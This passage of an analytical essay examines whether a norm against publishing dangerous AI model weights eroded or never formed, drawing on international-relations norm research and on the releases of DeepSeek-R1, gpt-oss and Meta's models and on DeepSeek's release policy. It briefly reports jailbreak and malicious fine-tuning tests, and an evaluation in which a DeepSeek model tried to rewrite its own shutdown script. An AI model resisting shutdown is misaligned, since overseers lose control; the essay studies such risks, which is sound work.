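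Chinese developers had their own strong reasons to release weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed would protect a company only briefly in such a fast-moving field, and that publishing earned respect and helped attract talented staff. Open weights also let foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese company's servers run its models on their own machines. Liang's remark about respect suggests that the older norm of openness among researchers still mattered, so he and Meta may both have drawn on it without either persuading the other.

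Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models after Meta withheld Muse Spark in April 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August. This is rough evidence that they weren't following Meta's example, since some should have wavered if they were. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's example may still have mattered in 2023, when these companies were choosing their strategies, but they clearly did not need it by 2026.

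The influence may even have run the other way. Futurum Group thinks a reversal within five days looks more like a reaction than a planned strategy. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests Meta had noticed businesses' rising AI bills and their wish to control their own models. Zuckerberg presented open American models as an answer to Chinese ones.

Meta's models probably did more than its arguments to spread open weights. Cheap, capable models gave many companies a practical reason to support openness, and some of them then lobbied for it. An antipreneur can defend a norm effectively by increasing the number of people who would lose out if it changed.

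### What "open" means in Meta's licences

Critics objected from the beginning that Meta was not promoting openness. In software, "open source" means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. The licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, and it banned certain uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, said within days that the licence didn't qualify. In 2024 it published a definition for AI that also requires the training code and detailed information about the data. Later Llama licences also denied people and companies based in the European Union the right to build on some models that handle images.

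Meta gained from using the term "open source" anyway. Software developers already respected open source, and the term also has legal value because the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risks. Meta's practice in 2026 was more varied. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and Muse Spark Open under "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. It did not share the weights of Muse Wonder outside the company. Meta set stricter terms for its more capable models, which were therefore more valuable and possibly more dangerous.

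The label hardly matters for the restraint norm. Meta banned military use of Llama, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted it anyway. A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies could use Llama.

### Self-interest

The more serious objection is that Meta's principles changed with its commercial position. In 2023 it was behind OpenAI and had no AI service to sell, so a free model could hurt its rivals at little cost to Meta. It earned its money from advertising, but PPC Land could not find that word in the August 2026 essay, where "balance of power" appears 23 times. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta could afford openness because it didn't sell access to models. By October 2026 it was selling access to Muse Wonder through an API and a subscription, and withholding the weights.

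This is good evidence about Meta's motives, but self-interested actors can still change or preserve norms. Bloomfield describes how banks resisted stricter regulation after the 2008 financial crisis by lobbying and warning of disaster, while accounting firms and credit rating agencies promoted ethical financial products. The reforms made only small changes to the system. The gun lobby in Bob's study also defended its members' interests. Legislators can accept Meta's argument, and start-ups can build on its models, without believing that Meta is sincere.

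Motives matter more for how long support lasts. Dunant kept campaigning for the wounded after he went bankrupt, but a company may stop supporting a norm when it becomes expensive. Open-weight releases continued after Meta's retreat because Chinese companies and many smaller developers had their own reasons to keep making them.

Meta's explanations suggest that it felt some pressure from both norms. When it withheld Muse Spark in April 2026, it said it hoped to open later versions, which a company selling an ordinary product would not need to say. When it published Muse Spark Open, it reported that the model met its safety thresholds. These statements are weak evidence, because they were easy to make and Meta had customers and regulators to reassure. Meta's handling of Muse Wonder will be more informative once the company has a better model to sell. If Meta then publishes the weights without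 explaining why they are safe, commercial interest will look like the main reason it withheld them. If it still withholds the obsolete model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, Meta will have shown restraint that its business doesn't require.

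## Losing a norm: erosion or failure to form

In 2019 OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2, and researchers argued about it throughout. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a far more capable model, all at once, and few people asked whether it should have. A norm can erode only after it is established, so this contrast is evidence of erosion only if most developers had once accepted a duty to withhold dangerous weights. If they never did, the norm failed to form, and DeepSeek did not break one.

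People who want more restraint can appeal to what developers once accepted if a norm is eroding, but if the norm never formed, they still have to persuade developers that the duty exists.

### Torture after 2001

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends with internalisation and has no stage for decline. The history of the ban on torture shows why it might need one. The United States was a main supporter of the ban, which was among the strongest international norms, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials authorised brutal interrogations of suspected terrorists.

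McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, describes the norm against torture declining in several steps. Members of the Bush administration, whom he calls norm revisionists, presented torture as necessary in the war on terror and reinterpreted the country's obligations to allow it. Many Americans then came to see torture as useful and acceptable, which McKeown considers a crisis of legitimacy for the norm inside the United States. He thought further torture by liberal states might cause a similar crisis internationally, although most of the world still believed the ban was right.

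The political scientist Charli Carpenter discussed a later version of this argument in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012). She liked McKeown's comparison of the administration with campaigners against land mines, since both had changed how people framed an issue, but she doubted his evidence. She thought he relied too heavily on the American public's apathy, and that other governments' reactions would have been a better measure of an international norm. She also pointed out that a violation may damage the violator's reputation and leave the norm intact.

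Carpenter drew a practical worry from McKeown's argument. If claiming a right to break a norm harms it more than breaking it and denying the violation, activists who demand that a government state its policy may make things worse by prompting it to claim that right. Similarly, a developer that quietly publishes a risky model has broken the restraint norm once, but if critics press it to explain itself, it may reply that no developer should ever withhold weights.

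Later research suggests that the torture ban survived. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, report that other governments did not take up the American challenge and that it eventually stopped. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that violations even helped develop the norm. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human-rights bodies ruled that Greece and the United Kingdom had broken the ban, and in those rulings they worked out a definition of torture that shaped the United Nations convention of 1984. The committee that monitors the convention later found Israel and the United States in violation. In 2008, after disputes with both countries, it issued a general comment reaffirming that the ban allows no exceptions.

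Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz, who hold that norms rarely die, also concluded in 2022 that the torture ban had come out stronger. Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, suggest that related norms and institutions help a norm withstand challenges. They compare the norm of nuclear disarmament, which is part of the wider non-proliferation regime, with the norm against assassinating foreign enemies, which belongs to no such regime.

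The restraint norm had very little of this support. In 2019, no committee could rule that the Brown students had broken it or explain what they should have done. The norm also depended heavily on OpenAI. Fazal warns in *How Norms Die* that norms can disappear quickly when they depend on a dominant power's preferences and those preferences change.

### Violations that go unpunished

Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn explain decline more simply. They argue that a norm starts to erode when people break it and nobody punishes them, and others see that they can break it too. As in Granovetter's riot, each unpunished violation may be enough to reach the next person's threshold. Eventually people stop calling the behaviour a violation, and the norm no longer exists. One example they gave, in 2012, was the norm against hiring mercenaries.

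Panke and Petersohn (2016) later studied six cases in *Norm challenges and norm death* to find out why some of these challenges abolish a norm and others only limit it. Challengers usually negotiate if the norm belongs to an international organisation, and simply break it if it doesn't. They succeed only if they are stronger than the norm's defenders, and the outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm dies when circumstances change because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable circumstances survives but is reinterpreted to cover fewer cases.

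Both outcomes have parallels in AI. In 2019 several developers would not release models larger than the latest one OpenAI had released. That precise rule lapsed within months. The rule "withhold dangerous weights" is vague enough to survive almost anything, because developers can keep raising the level of danger at which it applies until it forbids nothing that anyone wants to publish.

Panke and Petersohn's findings don't clearly predict what will happen to restraint, because it combines a vague norm with rapidly changing circumstances. Violations are also hard to punish, since developers have no authority over one another. They can criticise a release or refuse to work with the company responsible, but they can't make it take the weights back.

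### Application and validity

Scholars disagree about whether public disputes weaken a norm or strengthen it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that the effect depends on the kind of dispute. In a dispute over *application*, people accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over *validity*, they disagree about whether anyone should follow the norm.

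Disputes over application are normal and often useful, because nobody can foresee every case when agreeing on a norm. Disputes over validity are more dangerous, particularly when they never end. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable as long as most people comply and still recognise violations as violations. They consider it to be eroding when violations are widespread and people no longer call them violations.

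Their example of a healthy dispute is the responsibility to protect, under which other countries should step in when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities such as genocide. Governments adopted it at a United Nations summit in 2005 and were soon arguing about it. In 2008 the French foreign minister wanted to apply it to Myanmar, whose military rulers had refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, and it became clear through the argument that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. Governments argued again over Libya and Syria, but hardly anyone denied that states should protect their people.

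The ban on commercial whaling fared worse. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, with exceptions for scientific research and for indigenous communities. Commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. The early disputes were about the exceptions. The Makah, a people in the north-western United States, wanted permission to hunt again after some 70 years without whales in their waters. Japan worked hard to argue that its hunts were scientific. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not scientific, but Japan had accepted that the ban applied by defending the programme as research.

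In the 1990s the dispute turned to the ban itself. Its supporters had presented it as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left. When the scientists found that some species, such as the minke whale, were not endangered, whaling countries expected to resume hunting them, but the ban's supporters blocked or delayed any change. People in Norway, Iceland and Japan also resented the threats of sanctions, and campaigners' attacks on whaling ships added to their resentment. Several Caribbean and African governments joined the opposition because they believed countries had a right to use their own resources. Whaling had become a matter of principle, although it no longer had much economic value and people were eating less whale meat.

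The whaling ban's authority weakened faster than compliance with it. In 2012 Norway and Iceland caught 516 minke whales under formal objections to the ban, and Japan caught 424 whales of various species under research permits. These catches were small for an industry that had once driven whale populations towards collapse. Japan later left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

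Supporters of restraint in releasing AI models could make the same mistake. OpenAI justified staged release as a way to give people time to learn how dangerous GPT-2 was. If uncertainty about the danger is the reason for a norm, its supporters have to say what evidence would satisfy them. Otherwise, after several years without a disaster, developers can reasonably ask why they are still waiting.

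Disputes can also escalate when nobody listens to the people who object. Lesch and colleagues describe how several African governments turned against the International Criminal Court after it sought to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union first asked the United Nations Security Council to suspend the case, as the court's rules allowed. The Council took no action, and some governments began to denounce the court as a colonial institution. Al-Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment, and only Botswana and Malawi officially threatened to arrest him. The African Union called on its members to leave the court, but Burundi was the only African country that did.

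In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues compare these four modern cases with two historical ones, the transatlantic slave trade and privateering (the capture of enemy merchant vessels by private ships with a government license). They find that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their validity, and stay strong when challengers dispute only their application and the dispute eventually ends. In the modern cases, whether a dispute shifted to a norm's validity depended on whether the challengers thought international institutions treated them fairly. In the historical cases, it depended on how powerful the challengers were.

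A norm of restraint would also have a fairness problem. The companies that say the most about dangerous weights mostly sell access to closed models, so a smaller rival may suspect that the norm exists to protect their sales. The rival also has no neutral body to complain to.

### What each explanation predicts

Scholars treat the failure of norms to emerge as a separate subject from norm erosion. *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*, edited by Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener, groups Zoltán Búzás's chapter on failed emergence with the chapters on how norms emerge and change. The chapters on how norms gain and lose strength are in another part of the book.

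To tell erosion from failure to form, one has to know how strong the norm was at the start, which depends on the measure used. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, note that scholars variously measure strength by a norm's place in law and institutions, by whether people comply with it, or by *concordance*, roughly how far people endorse it in what they say. These measures often lead to competing conclusions.

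Whether the norm of withholding model weights eroded depends on whether a scholar measures compliance or public agreement. In 2021 nearly every company with a model like GPT-3 was withholding the weights, so a scholar measuring compliance would have found a strong norm then and would see erosion in the releases that followed. Measuring public agreement would have turned up a few supporters of the norm in both 2021 and 2025.

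The table gives the predictions of each hypothesis, along with those of a third possibility, that the norm is still alive.

| What to look for | Erosion | Failed emergence | A living norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the releases | Most developers accept the duty | A few accept it, and the rest withhold for other reasons | Most developers accept the duty |
| The first releases | Publishers make excuses, and other developers condemn them | Publishers see nothing to excuse, and few object | Publishers explain why their models are safe |
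| Later releases | Excuses and condemnation give way to silence | Little changes | Explanations continue, and developers condemn careless releases |

Whether a norm has eroded or never formed, later releases draw neither justification nor condemnation, so only the order of events can distinguish the two cases. If a norm had eroded, we would expect the first releases to have drawn both. Some developers did offer justifications in 2019, but developers hardly condemned anyone for publishing, either then or when BigScience and Stability AI released their models in 2022.

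### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. The model had 671 billion parameters and worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's best models did. On several tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had released in full the month before and offered only as a service. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and invited people to train other models on R1's output. The technical paper explained how DeepSeek had trained the model but did not assess how malicious users might use it.

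DeepSeek thus gave no excuse for the release, and few people asked for one. A week later the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had expected. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI complained of copying, and said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, which had nothing to do with the weights.

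Other technology companies helped distribute R1. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was offering it to cloud customers by 29 January, and Amazon followed a day later. If these companies had believed that publishing the weights was wrong, they would probably have hesitated to sell access to the model.

Some people did raise safety concerns. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1, using a method designed to get round refusals, and it complied with all 50. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that R1 had done worse than almost any other model in his company's tests for information about biological weapons, because it refused nothing. He did not think current models were dangerous in this way yet, but he urged DeepSeek to take safety seriously as its models improved. This was the closest a fellow developer came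 to condemnation in the episode. It was still mild, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to criticise a free model, because it sells access to closed ones.

DeepSeek did eventually discuss the risks. When its researchers submitted their paper on R1 to *Nature*, reviewers objected that it said too little about safety, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. The version published in September 2025 rates R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and acknowledges that users could remove its safeguards by further training.

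The reviewers were enforcing the rule that developers should test their models and report the results. They did not ask DeepSeek to justify publishing the weights, which people had already been downloading for months. DeepSeek did not set out conditions for withholding weights until December 2026.

Erosion is a poor explanation for this episode. Those who ignored the restraint norm in January 2025 included academics, cloud companies and DeepSeek, and most of them had never supported it.

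### OpenAI changes its mind twice

OpenAI is a better candidate for erosion because it had once promoted restraint and had later moved further from openness. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not even disclose the model's size. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly in its early years. He expected everyone to see within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

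This was an attack on the validity of the openness norm, which fits the pattern of erosion much better than restraint does. Researchers had clearly accepted openness as a norm. They condemned OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 in 2019 and complained again about GPT-4, but by 2025 hardly anyone expected a leading American company to reveal the size of its best model. The norm survived in a more limited form among academics, Chinese companies and Meta.

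Altman made his remark about "the wrong side of history" on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1, when a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would consider publishing some of its weights and more of its research. He said the company was discussing the idea, though it was not the highest priority, and he gave the remark as his personal view, which he said not everyone at OpenAI shared.

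It is easy to read too much into Altman's remark. He implied that withholding had been a mistake and did not mention danger, so he seemed to be disputing the norm's validity. Saying that OpenAI's older models were now safe to publish would have been a claim about its application. But the question covered research papers as well as weights, he spoke only for himself, and OpenAI continued to withhold the weights of its best models. If a norm collapsed at that moment, the company's conduct over the next six months is hard to explain.

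In March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish a language model, and said the company would do extra safety work because people would modify it. In July he postponed the release for more tests, noting that the weights couldn't be taken back once they were out. On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

### The tests on gpt-oss

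Before the larger model's release, OpenAI's researchers tested it with a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let it search the web and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

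The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models and with a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches "High" capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High in both fields. It might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open models. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to publish the model.

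On the biology test where gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's closed model, the best models scored within five points of the researchers' estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Such close scores can mean that the models are almost equally dangerous, or that the test is too easy to separate them.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is an argument from marginal risk. It gave OpenAI good reason to think the release would change little, but gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

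In February 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic conceded that month that it couldn't confidently rule out its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 helping some state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. When a test is inconclusive, a company can add safeguards to a hosted model, but before publishing weights it has to decide how much doubt it will accept.

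OpenAI's care is nonetheless good evidence against erosion within the company, because a company that no longer recognised a duty to withhold dangerous weights would not have needed to measure the danger so carefully. OpenAI delayed a product, asked outside experts to review its methods, and published results that critics could use against it. In July 2025 it had also begun to treat its hosted ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, and it did not publish that model's weights. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep the agent closed, so withholding the weights doesn't prove that the threshold changed its behaviour.

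### Six statements

One way to classify a public statement about publishing weights is to ask whether the speaker's reason for publishing would still hold if the model had turned out to be dangerous. If it would, the speaker is disputing whether the restraint norm is valid. Otherwise, the dispute is over how the norm applies. The table applies this test to five statements. Sutskever's is different because he was rejecting the openness norm.

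| Speaker and date | Statement | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, March 2023 | It is unwise to open-source powerful AI | Validity of the openness norm |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI has been on the wrong side of history | Leans towards validity of the restraint norm |
| Dario Amodei, February 2025 | R1 refuses nothing but is not yet dangerous | Application |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | The fine-tuned gpt-oss stays below the threshold for High capability | Application |
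| DeepSeek's researchers, September 2025 | R1's own safety is moderate, and users could remove its safeguards | Application, though they wrote after the release |
| Mark Zuckerberg, August 2026 | The most dangerous course is for laboratories to keep powerful models to themselves | Leans towards validity, though Meta still sets safety criteria for its releases |

By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, the three disputes over application are a good sign for the restraint norm. But people who discuss danger in public are more likely than others to care about it, and a table of statements leaves out the many developers who published weights in these years and said little or nothing about misuse.

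Speakers can also use a norm's own language to resist it. *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (2017) describes how governments draw on a norm's content to avoid rejecting it openly. Lesch and colleagues warn that a dispute over how a norm applies can hide a deeper challenge to it. For example, a developer might run safety tests before every release and always find that the model is safe enough. Outsiders could tell that the developer took the duty seriously only if it sometimes withheld a model it wanted to publish.

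For the field as a whole, the evidence better fits a norm that never formed than one that eroded. Most developers had never publicly accepted a duty to withhold dangerous weights. Few of them had condemned earlier releases, so R1 drew little condemnation. The main exception is OpenAI, which explained its 2025 decision with far better evidence than it had offered in 2019. A few companies seem to have kept the norm.

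### The gap between open and closed models

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public on 3 December. He put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, was six months to a year for models in general.

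The gap between the best open model and the best closed one can shrink without restraint weakening, because it doesn't measure how many developers withhold their weights. If nine developers out of ten withhold and the tenth publishes a model that is three months behind, the gap is three months. It would be wider, at a year, if nine of the ten published models that were all a year behind, even though far fewer developers would be showing restraint.

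The gap can also change even if nobody's views on publishing do. Developers of open models can catch up by training on the output of closed ones, or fall behind because they can't buy enough chips. Closed developers may also speed up.

More restraint can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. Raschka's method compares open models with closed ones that the public can use, so when a company withholds its strongest model from the public, open models appear closer to the frontier than they are.

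Comparing dangerous abilities with harmless ones would be more informative. If developers withheld only dangerous weights, open models would trail further in hacking or biology than in translation or essay writing. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity is longer than Raschka's estimate of the general lag. But the two estimates used different tests at different times, and developers of open models may have put less effort into training for security work.

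## Writing a norm down: developers' conditions for releasing weights

In 2019 the Partnership on AI's questions about publication contained no rule that a developer could break. By the end of 2026 several developers had written their own rules. DeepSeek wrote the most detailed one about weights, less than two years after it published R1 without saying why that was safe.

### What a written rule adds

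Scholars call this step *institutionalisation*. While a norm is unwritten, each developer can decide what "dangerous" means after seeing its own test results. A written rule sets the standard in advance and establishes who decides whether a model meets it. Outsiders can also compare the rule with what the developer later does.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that failed all four tests for a norm, promises not to publish any model that scores above 50 on a named hacking test. If it publishes one that scores 58, anyone can download the weights, run the test and show that Larkfield broke its promise. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a promise about a hosted model, because Larkfield could change the model or its filters at any time.

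Writing a norm down can also weaken it. A company that drafts its own rule can set the limit so high that none of its models will reach it, then answer critics by pointing out that it followed the rule.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on the evening of 3 December 2026. The next day, Guancha noticed that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website and reported on it using copies that users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. In the summary, DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and says that openness is not itself a risk.

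The policy covers four kinds of risk. DeepSeek asks whether a model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and whether it makes any stage of chemical or biological weapons work easier, from design to use. The third risk, harmful manipulation, means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people with important decisions to make. According to Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), the fourth risk, loss of control, is a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Signs include a model copying itself, deceiving people and seeking power.

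In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the difference between the first two questions by noting that a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so. The absence of that tendency is less reassuring once the weights are public, because a user can train it into the model.

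The third question has different answers for a hosted model and a downloaded one, so DeepSeek tests candidates for open release without its service's filters. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails and 40% without them. Anyone who approved a download based on the hosted results would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than three.

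Switching off the filters still leaves the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. A malicious user can remove those too, so a stricter test would first fine-tune the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three levels by comparing it with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the *frontier*, the world's leading models available through a controlled service. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

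| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a margin of safety and DeepSeek documents it internally |

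At L2, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release, the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-2, and prefer safeguards that still work after publication. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one such safeguard, since a user can't restore what was removed by changing a setting.

As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes, DeepSeek sets a level for each risk area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and translation and still be L3 for hacking. Since nobody can publish a model's weights without also releasing its hacking ability, the model's highest level across the four risk areas effectively decides how DeepSeek must treat it.

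If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any open release at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them.

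Crootof asked in 2019 whether researchers, their employers or an outside body should make these decisions. DeepSeek makes them within the company. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's safety evaluators must be organisationally separate from the staff who manage a model's release, which should make it harder for a product manager to soften a test result. But product staff also sit on the committee that acts on the result.

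DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every release. The card will confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for publishing. It will also describe the training data. This would be an improvement, since Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquired its data.

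According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. Outsiders would learn that the committee had found the margin sufficient, but not how large it was. This matters most at L3, where DeepSeek can release the weights only if the margin is sufficient.

### A threshold that moves

DeepSeek's levels are *relative thresholds*, because they depend on what other developers have built. Suppose, using invented scores, that the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the frontier model scores 80, and two unreleased DeepSeek models score 65 and 82. The levels of DeepSeek's two models could change if other developers built stronger models, without any change to DeepSeek's models. In practice, DeepSeek relies more on expert judgement than on fixed numbers.

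| Event | Best open-weight model | Frontier | Model scoring 65 | Model scoring 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A rival publishes weights scoring 70 | 70 | 80 | L1 | L3 |
| A closed developer launches a service scoring 90 | 70 | 90 | L1 | L2 |
| A rival publishes weights scoring 85 | 85 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

The first change is easy to defend, because once criminals can download a model that scores 70, one that scores 65 gives them little they don't already have. This is the argument from marginal risk, and it explains why DeepSeek would spend its committee's time on other models.

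The launch of the closed service is a weaker reason for relaxing the conditions. Nobody can download the new model, so publishing the one that scores 82 would help an attacker with no other access as much as before. Yet that model drops from L3 to L2 because a competitor in another country has improved its product. Defenders might use the hosted service to find and fix some flaws, but DeepSeek's level would change on launch day, before they had fixed anything.

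Relative thresholds also allow small steps to add up. From the starting position, three developers could publish models scoring 65, 70 and 75 in turn. Each release would be L2 under DeepSeek's rules and would add only five points to what was already public, but together they would add fifteen. DeepSeek says it will record each release's marginal and cumulative contribution to each risk. This should at least make the problem visible to the committee, but it does not set a point at which releases should stop.

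Measuring the frontier is difficult too. A closed model may refuse to attempt a hacking test, or its developer may offer it only to a few customers, so DeepSeek will often have to guess how capable it is. If DeepSeek underestimates the frontier, it will put its own models in too high a level, which at least makes the policy stricter.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank focused on American national security, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A model that trails the frontier by a year can still be dangerous. CNAS adds that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models, a difference that a ranking by ability would not show.

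### What the red lines add

Red lines are meant to deal with this by describing outcomes that are intolerable whatever other developers have published. DeepSeek takes them from the second version of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that the four risk areas have five categories of red line between them, each defined by where people use the model, who poses the threat and what abilities the model gives them. For example, an analyst might assess whether a model that a criminal gang has downloaded and runs on its own computers could find and exploit a flaw in a power grid's software without expert help.

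Suppose the red line for hacking in the invented example is 75. The model scoring 82 has crossed it, so DeepSeek cannot publish the weights at L3. After the closed developer launches its service, the model drops to L2, but DeepSeek still has to carry out a red-line analysis. The result should be the same because the red line is fixed, so the relative threshold does not weaken the rule here.

If even one reckless rival publishes weights scoring 85, the model scoring 82 becomes L1 and no longer has to undergo a red-line analysis, DeepSeek's strictest test. DeepSeek's general promise not to go ahead with an unacceptable risk might still stop the release.

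Withholding the weaker model would often protect nobody by that point, as DeepSeek could argue, but the weaker model may be smaller and run on cheaper computers, or be easier to retrain. An extra analysis would cost DeepSeek little compared with training the model.

Red lines can also make the policy more permissive. If every frontier model is far below the red lines, DeepSeek may publish a model more capable than all of them. The policy therefore does not require the most capable models to stay closed. But the red lines depend on accurate measurements, and Zhidongxi asks how anyone will quantify the margin of safety.

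### Promises to the White House

Seven American companies had made public promises about weights three years earlier, in July 2023, as part of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

The companies promised internal and external testing of their models before release. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal staff by storing them securely and limiting access to employees who needed it. The White House announcement said the companies agreed that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Under this wording, a company could consider the risks, accept them and publish. The signatories evidently did not understand it as a ban on open weights, since Meta had published Llama 2 three days before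 the announcement and Stability AI joined in September.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already available, such as GPT-4. This threshold was also relative, and the text left unclear whether it would rise as companies released better models.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies' compliance based on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct.

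| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average overall score | 53% |
| Average score for securing weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for securing weights | 11 of 16 |

Since eleven companies scored zero, the other five must have averaged a little over 50% for the overall average to reach 17%. Nearly the whole group was weak at securing weights, including companies that did well elsewhere.

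The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights well. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security from potential thieves, but they could describe their precautions in general terms or let an auditor confirm them. Most had done too little of either to earn a single point. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they keep their promises in a form that others can verify. A written commitment gives outsiders a standard for judging a company, but they can't apply it without that information.

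A developer that withholds weights for fear of misuse should also guard them well, but no one could check from the public record whether most of these companies did.

### The Seoul commitments

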